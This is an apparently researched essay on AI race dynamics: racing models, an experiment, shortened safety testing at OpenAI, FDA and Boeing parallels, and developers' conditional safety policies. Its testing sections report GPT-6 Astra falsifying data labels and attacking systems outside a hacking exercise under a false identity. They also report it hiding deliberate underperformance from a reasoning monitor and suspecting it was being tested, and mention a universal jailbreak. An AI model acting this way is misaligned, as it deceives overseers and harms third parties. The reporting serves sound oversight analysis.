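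An experiment with people gives some evidence that falling behind encourages risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. After the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe moves half the time would have a 30% chance of a setback.

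The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that players who disliked risk would choose fewer unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 60% and 90% groups made unsafe moves about equally often. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were nearly twice as high in the round after an opponent made one. Players who were behind also made more unsafe moves than players who were ahead.

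The effect of the opponent's last move was clear in every version of the analysis, but the effect of being behind was less reliable. In one of the two fullest versions, it could easily have been due to chance. The researchers found both patterns after their planned tests had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment. Players could see each other's moves and progress, so the results are little evidence of how people would act against a rival they can't see.

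In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same game and chose more extreme strategies than people did. This would matter if developers let AI systems make such decisions, but it is poor evidence of how a company's directors would behave.

### What if nobody can tell whether the rival has stopped?

A leader that stops to test may want proof that its rival has stopped too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits rises as the leading company's technology advances. The risk comes from developing the technology, so once both have stopped, they can keep earning from the technology they have.

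A company gains by continuing development if the proportional rise in its profits is greater than the added risk. Suppose another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% if its rival made no progress. The company would continue if that month added a 1% risk of disaster, but would want to stop if it added 4%. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the gain equals the risk, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.

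This no longer holds if there is a long delay before each company learns that the other has stopped. A company that stops first gives up profits while its rival keeps advancing and raising the risk for both. Racing until disaster then becomes a stable outcome, even though both would be better off stopping. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but later than they should, because each would rather stop second. The average overshoot is at most proportional to the delay.

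Trust matters as well as speed. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its rival might never stop racing. If each thinks this is likely enough, both race until disaster, even if neither company is actually like that. With moderate trust, they might both stop immediately or both race until disaster. Somewhat faster detection can then make matters worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Only much faster detection removes this temptation.

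*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises another recent model in which companies choose their speed. In that model, hidden capabilities also make it harder to sustain a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a version of this problem in which rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. It assumes that those capabilities create no risk until the company deploys them. That looks optimistic, since the Hugging Face incident began in an internal test.

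A covert project can't show that it has stopped without revealing that it exists, and a government that closes its open projects can't easily prove that it has no hidden one. If finding a hidden project takes years and the race lasts months, these models predict racing unless trust is high.

### How careful should a leader be if it can't see its rival?

Secrecy can cover whether a rival exists, how advanced it is, or how its methods work. Each affects the leader's testing differently.

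When a rival's existence is completely secret, the leader is more careful because it sees no one to race. But a leader that suspects secret rivals in general may race against one that doesn't exist. American fear of a German atomic bomb had this effect during the Second World War, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

A small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests when such a fear justifies cutting corners. Suppose a rival exists with probability q and, if it exists, is 0.3 behind the leader and can see how careful the leader is. At e = 1, a leader that takes full precautions succeeds only if there is no rival, so its expected payoff is 1 − q. If it cuts its safety level to 0.3, it wins either way, and its expected payoff is 0.3. Cutting corners is therefore better only if q is above 70%. At e = 0.5,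 the threshold is about 62%.

Cutting corners is also worse for everyone else, even if the rival is real. If the leader takes full precautions, the rival can win with a safety level of almost 0.7, and the risk of disaster is about 30%. If the leader cuts corners to stay ahead, the risk is 70%. At e = 1 the leader may accept this because it thinks the rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Someone who didn't care which side won would want the leader to stay careful. But a real covert rival might be much less careful than the one in the model, since it may not know how careful it could be and still win.

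Secrecy about a rival's progress can make a leader more cautious or less. As shown earlier, it can stop two close rivals from cutting corners, but it can also stop a leader from learning that it has time to spare. In the discussion of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on Soviet spying, one reader argued that a leader without information about a rival should assume the rival is at least as advanced, and so do as little safety work as it can.

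In the model, this is too pessimistic. Suppose e = 1 and the leader thinks any lead from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If it chooses a safety level s, it wins when its lead is at least s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s). The best choice is 0.5, whereas a leader that assumed a lead of zero would take no precautions and cause a disaster for certain. The leader's ignorance still raises the risk. If the rival knows both positions, it overtakes half the time, always with a lower safety level than the leader's, and the overall risk of disaster is 62.5%. If the leader also knew its lead, the risk would average 50%. In this example, a hidden rival that can read about the leader's progress and testing is therefore more dangerous than one whose progress the leader can also see.

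Keeping methods secret generally gives the leader more time to test, because rivals find it harder to copy them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a historian's estimate that without spies, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years after its actual first test in 1949. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees were spies, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The time this saved is uncertain, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information laboriously before using it.

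Spying may also increase enmity. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.5 when enmity is 0.5, and can take full precautions. If spies cut its lead to 0.3, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 40%. If discovering the spies then raises enmity to 0.75, the risk becomes 60%. The essay concludes that people worried about AI safety have a reason to oppose spying even if they don't care which side wins.

But keeping methods secret also harms safety in some ways. Outsiders can't check the system, and warnings may not reach everyone who needs them. Background checks on staff could drive good researchers from a careful developer to a careless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

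A leader could avoid some of these problems by publishing its capabilities and safety methods while keeping its other methods secret. This would help most when its lead was large and known. If two rivals were almost level in a very decisive race, publishing their capabilities could lead both to test less.

### Which assumptions matter most?

In the basic model, the winner takes the whole prize. In practice, leads in AI have changed hands within weeks, and companies in second place still have customers. When losing isn't final, enmity is effectively lower, and at e = 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 is enough for full precautions. This may explain why developers that are almost level still test their systems. The model implies that they would test less if they came to believe the next lead would be permanent.

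The modeled race is also a single contest, whereas real developers compete repeatedly and can respond to what others did last time. In the experiment, careful play by one side made the other more likely to be careful, an effect that can't appear in a single contest. But repeated play helps only if each side can see what the other did, so it offers little protection against a covert rival.

**In the model, safety work only slows a team down**, but in practice some of it saves time by preventing failures. If safety work saved half as much time as it took, a rival would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap. In the example with D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level would double to 0.6, and the risk would fall from 70% to 40%.

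Better safety methods can also encourage more risk-taking. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples with low enmity, both sides hold back from their most dangerous version when it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research reduces that chance below about 17%, both sides use that version at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster can rise. Further improvements reduce the risk again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is limited by its assumption that both sides learn about safety at the same rate, however much they invest in it.

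Finally, the model assumes that **a disaster hurts everyone** and that only the winner can cause one. Some failures, however, ruin only the developer responsible. Suppose that at e = 1 a failure by the leader left the whole prize to its rival. The rival would then expect 1 − s from waiting and s − 0.3 from overtaking. These are equal at s = 0.65, so the leader could take more than twice the precautions it could under the original assumption before its rival did better by overtaking.

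*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that customers discover unsafe conduct and refuse the product. Companies share the market in proportion to their speed. If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast as a careful competitor, its market share rises from 50% to 60%. Leaving aside any final prize, cutting corners is worthwhile only if the company's chance of being found out is below about 17%, which secrecy makes more likely.

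Disasters could also come from developers who don't win the race, for instance if a weaker model helps someone make a biological weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous, because each side then benefits from the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. When teams don't know their capabilities and enmity is 0.9, making safety depend equally on the winner and the loser lowers the level of safety they choose by up to 45%.

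### Do the reasons for racing also argue against it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is self-defeating under these assumptions, for three reasons.

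A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres first. The leader could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. A rival that didn't understand the stakes would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. If the rival thought it could win, the leader couldn't count on winning.

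The leader could also lose control of its own system. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its makers too if they couldn't control it. The leader's advantage would be decisive only if AI improved so fast that others had no time to respond, which is also when control would be hardest. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

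They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, racing alone 2, a race between both 1, and holding back alone 0. If the other side holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so the government does better by holding back if p is above one half. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the government would do better by racing whatever p was, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

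Whether governments face a trust dilemma depends largely on how likely they think they are to lose control or provoke an attack. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and hide the project might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. The argument also leaves out governments and companies that race for smaller gains, such as profits or ordinary military superiority. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which racing is less safe than a moratorium. Because even the front-runner may lose the race, it could prefer a moratorium out of self-interest.

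Racing also makes safety tests less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as AI's capabilities stay within the range they can control. Tests show developers how close they are to the limit of that range, but this helps only if they are willing to stop there. A developer that would continue whatever the tests found gets much less from testing, even if it tests as much as before.

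Secrecy weakens the case for restraint by lowering p. In the example, a government that thought the other side was 60% likely to hold back would hold back too. If it then learned that a covert project could stay hidden for years and lowered its estimate to 40%, it would race, even if no such project existed.

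## Has competition shortened safety testing?

The race models predict that developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. There is fairly good evidence that safety testing became shorter at one company, OpenAI, between 2023 and 2025. The evidence that competition was the reason comes mostly from insiders and is strongest for one model, GPT-4o.

### How much time have testers had?

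Most comparisons start with GPT-4. Testers had the model for six months before its release in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. No rival to OpenAI had a comparable model at the time.

OpenAI spent far less time testing GPT-4o in May 2024. In the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported that the company fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Employees said they felt pressured to meet a launch date that managers had already chosen. One member of the testing team said the schedule was tight but a week was enough to finish the tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

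Seetharaman's (2024) Wall Street Journal article, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, gave a harsher account. According to the article, safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked up to 20 hours a day and couldn't double-check their results. After the launch, a further analysis reportedly found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card OpenAI published in August rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, and the company's rules allowed release at that level. The hurried tests may therefore have missed something, but the public record doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules.

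In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers feared OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, cites eight sources, who said tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Some testers had less than a week, and one said the company was being "reckless". The model was o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. METR, which tested o3 from outside, also said it had done its testing in a relatively short time.

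The best information for 2026 is about outside testers, because developers now describe those testers' work in system cards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI couldn't verify that the final version was safe from such attacks.

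Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI also reported limited testing time, though the card doesn't give the number of days.

| Model and release | Who tested | Time or access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers for OpenAI | Six months | City AM |
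| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff | One week, or nine days | Washington Post, Wall Street Journal |
| o3, April 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, for some less than a week | City AM, The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Jailbreak found in six hours; final safeguards not verified | Transformer |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days, two with visible reasoning | OpenAI |
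| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | "Limited"; some tests unfinished | OpenAI |

The rows measure different things. Apollo's three days were a small part of the testing of Astra, because OpenAI's own staff had the model for much longer and several other outside groups tested it too. Comparing those three days with GPT-4's six months would therefore exaggerate the decline. Across the industry, outside testers get anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The fall from GPT-4 to o3 is better evidence, because the same newspaper report compared the two and people who had worked on the tests described the change. But GPT-4 is only one starting point, and it may have been unusual.

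### What did outside testers conclude about GPT-6 Astra?

Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated scenarios. In one, Astra had to label data for research into the welfare of AI models, and it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. However, Astra's written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because Astra suspected a test so often and there was so little time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

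AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Every system the model could reach was simulated. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes by offering malicious code to an open-source project under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI didn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake had affected its behavior, and was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

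AISI also measured two abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but didn't directly test whether Astra can evade it. AISI found that Astra could solve much harder math problems than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning, and could control what its written reasoning contained. AISI hadn't finished testing Astra as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

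Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The testers' published statements are narrower. Apollo commented on its own results, and AISI on what it had and hadn't tested. Neither gave a verdict on the release, and the card doesn't record that either asked for a delay.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The company's main evidence was a comparison with its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on ordinary work. It doesn't resolve Apollo's doubt about how a model behaves when it suspects it is being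 tested, although OpenAI found a similar improvement after excluding cases where either model had voiced that suspicion.

More days would have let AISI finish its tests, but some problems need better methods at least as much as more time. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this without being told to.

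### Have developers published safety documents late?

Late safety documentation is easier to detect than shortened testing, because the release dates of a model and its model card are both public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google had labelled the first version experimental and said it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and critics accused Google of breaking commitments it had made to governments.

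xAI went further with Grok 4, which it released in July 2025 without any safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but outsiders couldn't check the results, and the model card didn't appear until 20 August, six weeks after the launch. OpenAI had a lapse of its own that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

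These cases are weak evidence about testing itself, because a company can test carefully and write up the results slowly, or publish a long document about hurried tests. A missing document does show that the company was willing to delay publication in order to launch, and it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the testing was careless or the write-up was just slow.

Developers have since published model cards more promptly. In November 2025, Google and xAI published theirs on the day they launched Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. OpenAI published Astra's long model card on the day of release. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement was voluntary.

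Astra's card also needed corrections. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures didn't show that the model was reliable. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. These changes could reflect haste or a willingness to correct mistakes in public, and the change log alone isn't enough to tell which.

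### What did Anthropic do when staff raised an alarm?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best documented case of a safety concern raised shortly before a planned launch. In a 2025 profile of Dario Amodei, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that senior safety staff messaged him in mid-February, days before the model was due to be released. They feared that without the right safeguards it could help someone make a biological weapon. At the time, competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

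The team responsible for such tests was at a security conference in Santa Cruz. They worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep to the schedule. Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way and should take longer.

The work took almost a week. The team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

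The case shows that a chief executive could put a test ahead of a launch date, and that the test didn't need to take long. It also shows how pressure can shorten testing without an order from above, since the testers themselves offered to rush. If Amodei had accepted, the published record might have shown a completed test and an on-time release, with no sign that three days had been too few.

The case is limited evidence of Anthropic's habits. Much of the account comes from Amodei, whose company advertises its caution, and reporters are more likely to hear about cases that reflect well on a company. Anthropic also did not have to make a more expensive decision, because the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or hold it back until stronger protections were ready.

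### Was competition the cause?

Seetharaman reported that OpenAI executives wanted to draw attention away from Google's annual developer conference by presenting GPT-4o before it. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before the conference began. That date fits the reported motive, and the two together are better evidence than either would be alone.

The evidence that competition shortened o3's safety testing is testimony. The Decoder relays the sources' view that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Eight sources are a good number for a newspaper report, but people unhappy with the testing had more reason to talk to a reporter, and each may have seen only part of it. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it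 had kept the promise. Someone in that position can reliably report how long their own test lasted, but can less reliably explain the reason for its length.

Executives have also described the pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei admitted his company struggles to balance safety with profits. A year earlier, he had told Bloomberg Businessweek that "You can't really fight the market head-on". The admission is more credible because it is awkward for the head of a company that sells itself on safety. But he was describing pressure in general and didn't say that Anthropic had shortened any particular test.

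Release dates by themselves are poor evidence. OpenAI launched Astra in a week when Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). With so many releases, some will fall close together by chance. If a company's rivals make k releases a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a week of its own launch, before or after, is

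1 − e^(−14k/365).

This is 37% with 12 rival releases a year and 60% with 24. A company might also finish a model early and hold it back to spoil a rival's launch, in which case competition would have given testers more time.

Even a company with no competitors would be under pressure to release quickly, because it would lose revenue by waiting and would still have investors. Anthropic's investment round in February 2025 would have been a reason to hurry even without OpenAI, although investors presumably cared how Anthropic compared with others.

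The most useful evidence would be internal documents showing who chose a launch date, when they chose it, and what they knew about the remaining tests, but very few are public. For GPT-4o, the reporting supports the conclusion that OpenAI shortened testing because of a rival's schedule. For o3, competition probably contributed to shorter testing. For Astra, nobody has shown why Apollo had only three days for testing, and OpenAI had accepted weeks of halted training that same summer, which is hard to explain if it cared only about speed.

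### Could tests simply need less time now?

OpenAI explained the shorter tests of 2025 differently, telling the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When Obsolete asked about the newspaper's report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety policy.

Automation saves a lot of time. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, counting only the model under attack. A single chip would have needed almost 23 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in 20 hours. Testing of this kind could therefore take far fewer days than GPT-4's and still involve far more attempts.

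Whether that makes up for the lost months depends on how much faster testers have become. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into the work. Suppose a fault takes an average of T days to find, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance of finding it within t days is then

1 − e^(−t/T).

With T = 60, six months of testing finds the fault 95% of the time and one week finds it 11% of the time. If automation made testers ten times as fast, a week of testing would find it 69% of the time. They would have to be about 26 times as fast to match six months of testing in a week. Such a speedup is plausible for tests that a computer can run and grade, but much less so for experts devising a new kind of attack, or for trials that measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory.

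More capable models can also take longer to test. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a web browser, then needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the browser's official version. Three days of testing would leave time for one such attempt and little time to study the result.

Developers may also have moved testing to an earlier stage. OpenAI now requires alignment tests before staff can use Astra-class models internally, followed by a period of restricted use. Its testers therefore learn a lot before the final weeks, which a count of the days before release would miss. But a model keeps changing after early tests. In 2025, critics told the Financial Times that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of some models instead of the ones it released, while OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. AISI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5 when it found a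 hole in one version of the safeguards and couldn't check the next.

Several kinds of record could separate these explanations:

- **Timing.** If competition is responsible, testing should become shorter when a rival's launch is near and longer when the developer has a comfortable lead. If automation is responsible, it should shorten steadily whatever rivals do.
- **Type of test.** Automation shouldn't shorten work that still depends on people. If expert attacks and laboratory trials have shrunk as much as automated tests, efficiency is a poor explanation.
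- **Faults found after release.** More efficient testing should leave no more faults for users to discover than slower testing did. Hurried testing should leave more.
- **Total effort.** Staff hours and computing time, counted from the first test of any version, would show whether developers have cut testing or only moved it.

Developers could publish most of this without revealing how their models work. Telling testers more carries some risk, because details of a model's design could reach competitors, and longer outside tests take more of a developer's time and money. Publishing the number of days each tester had would raise neither problem.

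### Do deadlines make safety reviews worse?

Medicine offers many more cases. A 1992 American law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees. In return, the agency agreed to decide on most standard applications within 12 months and most urgent ones within six. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched up in the weeks before the deadline.

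One study compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting the problems that appeared once patients were taking them.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

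An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the interval is wide, and the true figure in this example could be anything from 2.6% to 36%.

The researchers couldn't assign drugs to deadlines at random, so drugs approved at the last moment may have been harder to judge. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer to review. FDA staff also disputed the data and the result. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study in 2012.

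The study is good evidence that a deadline can lower the quality of a review even when the reviewers don't profit from sales. It isn't evidence about competition, because the FDA had no rival. Unlike the FDA, an AI developer also sets its own deadline and can move it, as Anthropic did. Researchers could apply the same design to AI models by comparing the faults found after hurried and unhurried launches. But they would have only a few dozen frontier releases to compare, and developers would first have to publish when testing began and ended.

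The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel in terms of competition. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and Boeing responded the next year by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The update included software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after the software acted on false readings, killing 346 people.

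The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020, after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. The committee listed production pressure first among five themes and said that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. Managers had hung a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software.

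The committee also had a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who checked its aircraft on behalf of the regulator. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities separately found signs of undue pressure on these employees.

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable to Boeing and the regulator, reporting in January 2020 that they had followed the established certification process. The House committee blamed faulty assumptions, concealment and weak oversight as well as the schedule, and it couldn't say how much each had contributed. Investigators also chose the case because it ended in disaster. Airbus faced the same competition and had no comparable crashes, so rivalry alone doesn't explain what happened at Boeing.

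Investigators could describe the pressure at Boeing in such detail only because they could demand its records after the crashes. AI developers could collect similar evidence without waiting for an accident. After every launch, they or an outside body could ask their safety testers the questions from Boeing's survey and publish the share who felt pressured to finish early.

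## What do leading developers do when a rival may not slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. In the second half of 2026, both also delayed some of their work without knowing whether anyone else would.

### What do the rules allow if a rival is careless?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI has to put sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it needs them during development too. A separate clause covers a rival that develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

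1. OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It acknowledges the change publicly.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Rodriguez paraphrases OpenAI's clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out all three of its conditions. A covert project could hardly trigger the clause, because OpenAI would first have to confirm what the project had built and how well its owners had protected it.

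An open rival can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have released. Under the framework, the three conditions don't apply to that judgement.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Whether Anthropic delays development now depends on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors.

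The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. For example, once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It recommends that every frontier developer also make a strong case that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to following the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It would not have that confidence in a close race against a less careful rival, so this commitment would not apply, and neither would the one that depends on Anthropic having a significant lead.

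Anthropic announced a delay at the end of November 2026. Its policy didn't seem to require one, because Anthropic and OpenAI were about level at the time, but Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.

Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's earlier release could change whether that response applied. xAI's August 2025 framework set fixed limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. These limits don't depend on what rivals do, although xAI can change them.

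Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since revisited their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic writes in it that the situation it fears, pausing while others press on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework when it found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level for hacking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

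### Do such clauses let the least careful developer set the standard?

Anthropic defends its approach by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's argument is more about safeguards than pauses. It argues that its refusals protect fewer people if a rival's model already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks.

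This reasoning is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who can't get help from one model may use another, but a model that escapes its developer is an additional danger even if others have already escaped. Suppose a careless rival has a 5% chance of losing control of its system and a careful developer has an independent 1% chance. The chance that at least one loses control is about 6%. If the careful developer relaxes its precautions and its risk also rises to 5%, the combined chance is almost 10%.

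OpenAI's first condition should prevent a change like that, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly risk of some disaster to 10%, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each could reasonably call its contribution too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk to 12.5%.

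Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The charge that such a clause lets the least careful developer set the standard is partly right. Two developers with equal safeguards couldn't use the clause against each other, because each would have protections comparable to the other's. But a third developer with very weak safeguards would lower the minimum for both, since each would only have to stay somewhat more protective than the third.

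Anthropic's rule has a different weakness. It commits the company to delay when it is well ahead and has the least to lose by delaying. It leaves the company free to proceed in a close race, where the models in the previous sections predict the strongest temptation to cut corners. An unconditional promise would be better only if Anthropic kept it under that pressure, and its decision to drop the earlier pledge suggests the company doubted it would.

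The heads of both companies have since made broader promises. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Neither promise mentions competitors, but neither includes a test for when it would apply.

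### What did OpenAI's pauses cost?

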